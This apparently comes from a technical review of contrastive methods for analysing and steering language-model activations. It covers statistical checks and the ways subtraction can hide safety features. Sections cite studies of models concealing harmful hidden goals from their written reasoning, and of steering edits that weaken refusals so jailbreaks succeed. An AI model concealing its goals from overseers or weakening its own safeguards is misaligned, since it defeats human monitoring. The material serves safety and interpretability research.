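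Sharing the background can also make two halves of the data appear to agree when there is no real difference to find. Suppose the target and background have the same true mean and the same number of inputs. If we split the target but subtract the same background mean from both halves, the two differences will have a cosine of about 0.33, because they contain the same error in the background mean. Splitting the background as well brings the cosine down to about 0.

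Even a clean split measures only sampling precision. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) makes this point about cells in which researchers have altered a gene. Comparing random halves of the cells shows how precisely one experiment measures the resulting shift. A stricter test alters the same gene with a different guide molecule. Once the analysis controlled for the size of the shift, a score for how consistently the cells shifted did not predict whether two guides agreed (correlation 0.006 across 104 genes). For a language model, the equivalent of a second guide would be prompts from another author or template.

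### Varying the settings

A contrastive result depends on α, the layer, the token position and the background, so the analysis is worth repeating with different choices of each. A direction that appears at only one value of α could be an accident of that setting. The behaviour axis in the three-axis example ranked first over a wide range of α. Results from neighbouring layers should usually agree to some extent, because each layer adds to the output of the one before. The sycophancy circuits changed considerably with a new background draw, even though the new draw had a matching format.

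Trying many settings creates another chance to overfit. Eight values of α, 32 layers and three token positions make 768 combinations, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) guards against this by fitting on training data, choosing settings on validation data and reporting results on test data. For sparse autoencoder latents, the best single layer beat a combination of all layers in 99% of cases on the validation data but only 57% on the test data.

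A result that depends on one setting can still be real, since a network may represent something in only a few layers, but it needs confirmation on fresh data. If possible, one should also plant a known difference, as Xenos and colleagues did with topics, and check that the method handles it correctly.

### Interventions and specificity

The checks so far show that a difference in activations is real, but only ablation or steering can show whether the network uses it.

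Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output, so the intervention needs a control. For steering, the usual control is a set of random directions of the same length. If none of 100 random directions has as large an effect, chance is an unlikely explanation. But most random directions have little effect because they barely overlap with the few directions along which activations vary most, so a stricter control is the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length.

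A fair control for ablation should remove a similar amount of variance as the contrastive direction, not just have the same length. In 4,000 dimensions, ablating a random direction removes on average 1/4,000 of the variance, while a contrastive direction might account for 5%.

The intervention should also have a larger effect on the target than on the background. Its specificity is the difference:

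specificity = effect on the target − effect on the background

Suppose ablating a direction lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% on medical questions and from 80% to 55% on other questions. The drops are 30 and 25 points, so only 5 points are specific to medicine. Someone who measured only the medical questions would conclude that the direction was important for medicine and miss that most of the damage is general.

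Detecting a small specificity requires a lot of data. With 1,000 questions in each set, and assuming that every changed answer goes from right to wrong, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 5-point specificity is probably a real effect. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error is 4.5 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

Differences in starting accuracy can also mislead. If the background questions have four options and the model starts at 30%, its accuracy can fall by only about 5 points before it reaches chance. A fall of 30 points on the target would then give a specificity of 25, even though the ablation had removed all of the model's ability on the background and only 30 of its 55 points above chance on the target. It is better to choose a background on which the model starts with similar accuracy, and to test several intervention strengths.

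### Perfect detection with limited control

A direction can separate two conditions perfectly and still be a poor way to control the model. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues studied this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304-dimensional activations. They asked the model 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". It made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

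A linear classifier separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. With 100 inputs in 2,304 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling perfectly, so this result is informative only because Galeone and colleagues scored each question with a classifier that was not trained on it. The difference of means also had an AUC of 1.000, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

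They also built two directions, one for detection and one for refusal, from the output matrix, which assigns a direction to each token. The detection direction favoured cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction favoured words such as "No" and "cannot" over ones such as "Yes". Steering with the detection direction lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, with no false refusals on the real questions. The phrase "failed control" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for this direction, although it fits the difference of means.

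The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.12, compared with a typical chance value of 0.02. Across four instruction-tuned models, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The word lists probably explain much of this small overlap, which Galeone and colleagues treat as a stable property of the models. In both directions, "I" has a positive sign and "The" a negative one, while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the output directions of different tokens were equally long and at right angles, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The difference of means, which doesn't depend on a word list, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

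The cosine also does not predict which behaviours one can steer. One direction from the output matrix detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its JSON output in code marks. Adding it removed the marks on every query, while none of 100 random directions of equal length did. Yet it was almost perpendicular to a direction built from activations with and without the marks. The two behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction also detected them, with an AUC close to 1 for the code marks and about 0.7 for invented things.

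Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction and used it to steer the model on harder questions. Compared with no steering, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler fabrications, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They did not test the unrotated direction on these questions, so it is unclear how much the rotation helped. In their earlier test on 20 invented questions, the model refused 18 with the rotated direction and 17 with the unrotated one.

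Many directions can separate the same two conditions, and the network may act on only some of them or on none. Good held-out separation therefore supports using a contrastive direction as a monitor, but is weak evidence that the direction drives the behaviour. For example, the strong separation Lee and colleagues found between harmful and harmless requests is evidence of detection. Failure to steer with a direction is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since it could do so through another direction or a nonlinear route.

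### Activation values and gradients

Drechsel and Herbold tested whether detection and control require different measurements. They studied 15 tasks in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Each example pairs a context with a correct word and an alternative, such as "he" and "she". They measured how three quantities differed between the two words: the activation after the word, the gradient of the model's error with respect to the activation just before the word, and the gradient with respect to the weights. They then either averaged the differences or trained a small model with a single hidden value to predict them.

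A feature's detection score was the lowest of several measurements of how well it separated its class from neutral text and from rival classes. A feature for "he" that was also active on "she" would therefore score badly. The intervention score was the average change in the target word's probability when strengthening and weakening the feature. To exclude general damage, interventions could lower a language-modelling score on neutral text by at most 1%.

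Averaged activations were best for detection, and averaged weight gradients were best for intervention. Averaged activation gradients were about twice as effective for intervention as averaged activations, even though both methods add a direction to the activations. The table gives detection and intervention scores for Qwen-3.5-2B, both multiplied by 100. In the names task, the model has to predict which of two people receives something.

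| Method | Gender | Country | Religion | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 100.0 / 2.0 | 100.0 / 8.0 | 97.9 / 1.8 | 100.0 / 19.8 |
| Activation gradients | 88.7 / 23.4 | 82.0 / 17.4 | 92.2 / 10.3 | 99.0 / 40.0 |
| Weight gradients | 100.0 / 12.8 | 96.1 / 21.3 | 86.1 / 6.4 | 99.5 / 49.0 |
| Linear classifier | 100.0 / 0.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 100.0 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 0.5 |

The linear classifier detected all four features perfectly but had almost no effect when used for steering. One exception to the pattern is gender in Mistral-7B, where activations scored 37.6 on intervention and both kinds of gradient scored about 25.

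Gradients have a built-in advantage in this test because they show which small change would make the target word more likely, and the intervention score measures that word's probability. Drechsel and Herbold did not measure effects on longer outputs. The methods also use different positions. The two versions of an example are identical until the target word, so their activations differ only once it appears. The gradients come from just before the word, where Ye and colleagues found the best steering signal. Position probably doesn't explain the gradients' whole advantage, though. When Drechsel and Herbold chose sparse autoencoder latents using activations from before the word, the average intervention score rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods.

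The choice of layer also matters. Both tests used the layer with the best detection on validation data. Compared with using all layers, using this single layer raised the detection score of averaged activations by 0.095 but lowered their intervention score by 0.028. For activation gradients, it raised both scores, by 0.207 and 0.072. When both methods used all layers, the advantage of activation gradients in steering mostly disappeared, while weight gradients remained ahead. A researcher who wants to steer with a contrastive direction should therefore choose the layer by the direction's steering effect on validation data, not by how well the direction separates the two sets.

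## What subtraction hides, and the risk for safety

The checks in the previous section test only the features that a contrast finds. Subtraction cancels any feature that is equally strong in the target data and the background, so these checks miss it. The network may still need that feature to refuse dangerous requests, or may use it to do harm.

Subtraction can lead to three kinds of error:

- Oversight: a researcher misses a safety-relevant feature because the background has it too.
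- Collateral damage: an edit to the network removes or shifts shared structure and so damages a safety feature.
- Incomplete removal: an edit confined to specific structure leaves a harmful behaviour running on shared parts.

An oversight is an error of analysis and does not change the network. Collateral damage and incomplete removal come from editing it, and avoiding one tends to cause the other. An edit that spares more shared structure may also leave more of a harmful behaviour in place.

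### A safety axis in both sets

The earlier contrastive PCA example had three uncorrelated axes: style, behaviour and a near-empty axis. Suppose there is also a safety axis, which tracks how dangerous a request is and has a variance of 4 in both the target and the background. The last column shows the target variance that remains after deleting the background's top two principal components.

| Axis | Target variance | Background variance | Score at α = 1 | Ratio | Left after deletion |
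|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Safety | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Near-empty | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 20 | 0.02 |

PCA on the target ranks the safety axis second of four, with almost a quarter of the variance. Contrastive PCA with α = 1 gives it a score of 0 and ranks it last, below an axis with 1/200 of its variance. The variance ratio also ranks the safety axis last. No α would put it first, because the style axis scores higher whenever α is below 1.2 and the behaviour axis scores higher whenever α is above about 0.29. More data would only bring the measured score closer to 0.

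Deleting the leading background components is a cruder way to discount shared structure. Here those components are style and safety, so deleting them removes the safety axis entirely. Doing this to stored activations only hides the axis from the researcher, but doing it in a running network would remove information that later layers could otherwise use to determine whether the model refuses.

Ablating the behaviour axis can leave a harmful behaviour mostly intact if structure shared with the background also contributes to it. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are 4, with 1 coming from the behaviour axis and 3 from shared structure. Ablating the axis lowers the log-odds to 3, so the probability of the answer falls only from 98% to 95%. The edit could still do well on a test of specificity, since it might not affect the background at all.

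### Features that a contrast can miss

In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) measure a shared feature that matters for safety. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and gave each one a goal in its system prompt, the instructions a developer supplies before a conversation starts. Some goals were harmless, such as a rule about style, and others were harmful, such as promoting a fictional investment.

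Both prompts in each pair gave the model a goal, but only one told it to keep the goal out of its written reasoning. Averaging the differences within pairs gave one concealment direction for harmless goals and another for harmful goals. In MiniMax-M2.5, with 40 pairs of each kind, the cosine between the two directions was 0.804.

Shi and colleagues judged how high that is by comparing it with a split-half ceiling, as in the previous section. All figures in the table use half-sized samples so that they are comparable, which is why the MiniMax value is lower than 0.804.

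| Model | Harmless against harmful | Ceiling | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.723 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.962 | 0.983–0.985 | 0.027 |

Dividing each cosine by its ceiling gives an estimate of the underlying similarity, about 0.85 for MiniMax and 0.98 for the two Qwen models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models have effectively one concealment direction. The range for Qwen3-14B, 0.962 to 0.976, is slightly below its ceiling, so a small difference may remain in that model. In MiniMax, more of the direction depends on whether the goal is harmful.

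Suppose an auditor wants to find what distinguishes harmful hidden goals from harmless ones. A natural design would use concealed harmful goals as the target and concealed harmless goals as the background. Both averages would then contain the shift due to concealment, and subtraction would cancel most of it. If the two shifts are equally long and have cosine c, their difference is √(2 − 2c) times as long as either shift, and it is perpendicular to their average. The factor is 0.55 for a cosine of 0.85 and 0.20 for 0.98. This is an inference from the cosines, because Shi and colleagues did not run this contrast.

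The shifts may also differ in strength. If the concealment shift were 20% longer for harmful goals, about a fifth of it would remain after the subtraction. The auditor would then see concealment, but might mistake it for a minor feature.

The contrast would probably look successful in other respects. Shi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless goals using only prompts without concealment, and in all three models it classified every concealed prompt correctly. The concealment shift was nearly perpendicular to the classifier's axis, at 85° to 94°. A direction can therefore detect harmful goals very well while containing almost no information about concealment.

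The concealment direction also affects what the model writes. Without intervention, 37.5% of MiniMax's responses explicitly referred to the instructions in their reasoning. Adding the direction to the model's activations lowered this share to 21.9%, while subtracting it raised the share to 43.8%. The same effect appeared in Qwen3-14B but was weaker.

The contrast can also miss something when the background is an earlier checkpoint. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The training lowered a score for harmful responses from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before fine-tuning to those after it, and analysed the directions along which the activations had moved.

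Pan and colleagues point out that these directions can't include every feature the model uses to refuse. If the original model could already recognise toxic content, training would not have needed to change that ability, and a before-and-after comparison would not reveal it. For example, if harmful and harmless prompts lie 3 apart along some direction in both versions of the model, their separation adds 3²/4 = 2.25 to the variance in each, and subtraction with α = 1 cancels it. Lee and colleagues' comparison of aligned models with their base versions has the same limitation.

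Pan and colleagues argue this point rather than measure it, but one of their results fits it. In early layers, a direction fitted directly to the model's refusals predicted them better than the main direction of change did. One explanation is that the early layers already carried information about harmfulness before the fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest that the fitted direction combines several safety features, including early signs of harm.

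### How much tasks rely on shared parts

Whether an edit causes collateral damage or incomplete removal depends partly on how much a behaviour relies on parts that other behaviours use. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for circuits, the sets of components that contribute most to a task. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives something, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

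The procedure had four steps:

1. Alter a prompt so that the correct answer changes but little else does, for example by changing the numbers in a sum.
2. Estimate how much swapping each component's activation between the two versions would affect the answer, and keep the top 10% of components.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 examples of a task. The task's circuit consists of the components that recur in a chosen share of the examples.
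4. Set the circuit's activations to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani divided the two circuits into a shared core and two exclusive parts. The set-difference method for weights would select one of the exclusive parts. The circuits' components were attention heads and whole MLP modules, and for this test Li and Subramani required each component to recur in all 1,000 examples.

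Removing the shared core caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. The exclusive parts were not very specific to their tasks, since removing one usually hurt the other tasks about as much as its own, or more. On three of the tasks, removing the exclusive part did little more damage than removing a random set of similar components. Removing addition's exclusive part, however, eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

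The comparison probably overstates the importance of the shared core, because the core consists mostly of MLP modules. An MLP module has far more weights than an attention head, so removing one is likely to damage almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were common to all six tasks under a looser criterion that required them to recur in at least half of the examples. Fourteen were MLP modules, and the other three were attention heads that look general-purpose. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the current task.

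Li and Subramani got a different result when they repeated the analysis with smaller units, individual MLP neurons. They estimated importance with integrated gradients and relevance patching. The table uses the looser criterion. Reuse is the median share of an example's important units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit.

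| Units | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP modules | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP modules | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For heads and modules, removing an unrelated task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, so an edit at this level risks harming other tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example. They still had a large effect on most tasks, so the low coverage doesn't prove that an edit to them would be incomplete.

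On one task, about who receives something, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined this task in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder latents. Removing the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important 10% of latents made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from one example to the next. The behaviour survived because the contrast kept only what the examples had in common.

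The choice of method also strongly affected the circuits. With heads and modules as the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average. A component's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the task doesn't use it.

None of the six tasks involves safety, so this study shows only that the problem is plausible for safety behaviours. Li and Subramani also note that their results apply less directly to editing directions than to removing whole components. Editing a direction can change one use of a component without affecting its other uses.

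### Useful edits that weaken safeguards

More direct evidence of collateral damage comes from steering. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of steering direction from harmless data. They built one for compliance by pairing 100 harmless instructions with openings that either refused or complied. They built the other for formatting by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both directions worked as intended.

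| Before and after steering | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 9% → 6% | 2% → 0% | 18% → 1% |
| Valid JSON | 61% → 74% | 63% → 69% | 69% → 81% |

Both kinds of steering also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the increase was larger under automated attacks that reword a request repeatedly. Attack success rates exceeded 80% in some cases. All three models are fairly old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

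The result for compliance is easy to explain if models use the same direction for unnecessary and appropriate refusals. A contrast on harmless requests finds that direction but doesn't show that models also use it to refuse harmful ones. The result for JSON is more surprising because the pairs were well matched and had nothing to do with refusal. Xiong and colleagues argue that the steering makes a refusal less likely in the first few tokens of the answer and moves the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones.

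Even a small overlap between directions can have this effect if the steering is strong. Suppose the JSON direction has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction. Steering with a strength of 20 then lowers the refusal score by 2, which could be enough to make the model comply with a borderline request it would otherwise refuse. A researcher who looked only at the cosine might think the overlap was too small to matter.

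The usual test of specificity would have missed the problem, because the target and background sets both contained only harmless requests. The models had improved on every measure available in those sets.

Edits meant to improve safety can also damage it. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences to six models, one after the other. They had two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness, and always paired defences against different risks, which gave 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 combinations in all. They measured how much of the earlier defence's benefit the later one reversed:

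reversal = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (initial risk − risk after the first)

All three terms refer to the risk that the earlier defence targets. If the earlier defence lowers that risk from 60% to 40% and the later defence raises it to 45%, the reversal is 5/20 = 0.25. A negative value means that the later defence reduced the risk further.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, the later defence reduced its own target risk but increased the risk that the earlier defence had reduced. This count includes very small increases, but in 31 of the 57, the later defence reversed at least a tenth of the earlier benefit. Scores on a test of general knowledge mostly changed little, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the conflicts.

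Each combination had only one training run, so some individual results could be due to chance. But when one kind of safety training followed a fairness defence, it reversed 19% to 72% of the fairness benefit in all 12 cases, across two fairness defences and six models.

It is hard to predict from a defence's purpose whether it will conflict with another. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the same privacy defence raised the rate of harmful answers from 46.7% to 51.0% after one kind of safety training, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after another. Some pairs of defences also conflicted when applied in one order but not in the other.

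Meng and colleagues looked for a cause in 11 selected cases. For each risk, they estimated a direction by subtracting one mean activation from another, such as the mean on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. They then reset the activations along that direction to their values before the earlier defence, much as Minder and colleagues did with narrowly fine-tuned models. If this made the risk worse, the earlier defence had relied on shifting activations along that direction. In some of the conflicts, the later defence pushed the activations back along the same direction. This suggests that collateral damage to a shared direction is one cause of the conflicts, but the cases were selected, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

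### Arguments in favour of subtraction

Subtracting shared structure can also protect it, depending on what the researcher subtracts it from. In unlearning, the aim is to leave that structure intact, so Collapse of Irrelevant Representations removes common directions from the weight update, not from the network. In the four-axis example, removing style and safety from the activations would destroy the safety axis, while removing them from the update would prevent the update from acting on that axis.

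This protection makes removal incomplete, which may partly explain why tendencies such as encouraging cruelty were harder to unlearn than facts. It can also miss safety features, because methods such as RepSelect identify shared structure by its variance in the background, where a safety feature may rarely be active. Suppose a refusal coordinate is 10 on harmful requests and 0 on everything else. If harmful requests make up one in 10,000 background texts, the coordinate has a variance of only about 0.01. A filter that directs changes towards low-variance directions would not protect it.

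A null-space constraint protects ordinary behaviour more strictly. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, used one to make a model refuse harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones. Instead of adding one fixed vector, their method computes the vector from the activation h itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a learned matrix. The constraint is ΔH_b = 0, where the columns of H_b are activations on harmless prompts. To satisfy it, Sheng and colleagues write Δ = MP, where P projects onto the directions in which the harmless activations have no component. They fit M so that, for harmful prompts, Δh is close to the refusal direction.

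Suppose activations are three-dimensional and the harmless ones all lie in the plane of the first two axes. P then keeps only the third coordinate. A harmless activation (5, 2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so the steering does not change it. A harmful activation (4, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), which M can map to a vector that steers the model towards refusal. The method is closely related to contrastive PCA with a very large α, which also uses only directions where the background has no variance.

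Sheng and colleagues report more refusals under a range of attacks than with earlier steering methods, with little loss of general ability. But the method must fail, through incomplete removal, when a harmful prompt differs from harmless ones only within the protected space. For example, if a harmful prompt has the activation (4, 1, 0), P reduces it to zero and the steering does nothing.

The constraint also protects only the kinds of prompt in the sample, though this is inferred from the method and is not a result in the paper. With 1,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 dimensions, the constraint leaves at least 3,000 dimensions open to the edit. Harmless prompts of a kind missing from the sample may have large components in those dimensions. With many more prompts than dimensions, usually no direction has exactly zero activation, so one has to treat the smallest values as zero, which makes the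 protection approximate.

Another reply is that someone who asks what is particular to medical questions is right to discard grammar, even though the network can't answer the questions without it. On this view, overlooking what was discarded is a mistake in reading the result, which describes a difference, not everything important. Li and Subramani make a similar point about circuits. Models may generalise well partly because they reuse the same components for many tasks, which would make the shared core worth studying for its own sake.

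This reply is convincing for analysis but less so for edits, because an edit can change how the network processes every input, whatever question led to it. Xiong and colleagues' steering directions came from reasonable questions about compliance and formatting, but the directions still weakened refusals.

The evidence for the three errors is also uneven. Steering and successive defences have measurably damaged safeguards in several models. The evidence that subtraction weakens oversight is less direct, because none of these studies shows an auditor missing a dangerous feature as a result.

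### Reducing the risk

The easiest precaution is to report the shared structure beside the specific structure. For each leading direction of ordinary PCA on the target, researchers can give the variance in both sets as well as the difference. The smaller of the two variances is a simple measure of how much the sets share. In the four-axis example, it is 9 for style, 4 for safety, 0.5 for behaviour and 0.001 for the near-empty axis, so the safety axis moves from last place to second. For latents, the equivalent is a list of those active on a large fraction of both sets. Variance and frequency don't show whether a feature affects behaviour. To test that, researchers should also ablate the most prominent shared features.

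Using several backgrounds helps with oversight, because a feature can stay hidden only if every background contains it to about the same degree as the target. In the concealment example, the target is harmful goals with concealment. The table shows what remains after subtracting each background, assuming that concealment and harmfulness each add a separate shift of size 1.

| Background | Concealment | Harmful goal |
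|---|---|---|
| Harmless goal with concealment | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful goal without concealment | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless goal without concealment | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who used only the first background would miss concealment. The second background isolates it, and the third shows both shifts without separating them. The auditor should run the three contrasts separately, because pooling the backgrounds would mix the two shifts.

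Before an edit, it helps to list the features that the edit must preserve, such as refusing dangerous requests and recognising toxic content. Each needs a set of prompts that trigger it, because damage to a feature can't be detected on prompts where it is inactive. If the feature's direction is known, one can also calculate how far the edit moves activations along it. For steering, this is the strength times the cosine between the steering vector and the feature's direction, which would have given −2 in the JSON example.

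These prompts should also go into the background used for the edit. Including a feature in that background protects it from the edit, whereas for analysis the background should lack the feature one hopes to find. In the refusal coordinate example, raising the share of harmful requests in the background from one in 10,000 to one in five would raise the coordinate's variance from 0.01 to 16, and a variance-based filter would then exclude it from the edit. With a null-space constraint, one could add harmful requests that the model already refuses to the protected activations, so that an edit for formatting leaves those activations nearly unchanged. This wouldn't suit the refusal steering of Sheng and colleagues, which has to change the activations on harmful requests.

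Another option is to build the protection into training. Meng and colleagues developed a penalty that applies when a later defence pushes activations back along a direction that an earlier defence relies on. In six selected conflicts, the penalty reduced the loss of earlier protection, and the later defence still lowered the risk it targeted. The penalty needs a direction for each protection, so it can't preserve a safeguard whose direction nobody has found.

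Safety behaviour also needs retesting after every edit, even one that seems unrelated to it. The tests should cover all earlier protections and include reworded attacks as well as direct requests, since Xiong and colleagues found larger effects under attack. They also need enough requests to detect small changes. If an edit raises the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 8%, and each version of the model is tested on a separate sample of 400 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the increase could easily be mistaken for chance. With 2,000 requests for each version, the standard error is about 0.8 points and the increase would be clear. Giving both versions the same requests usually makes the comparison more precise.
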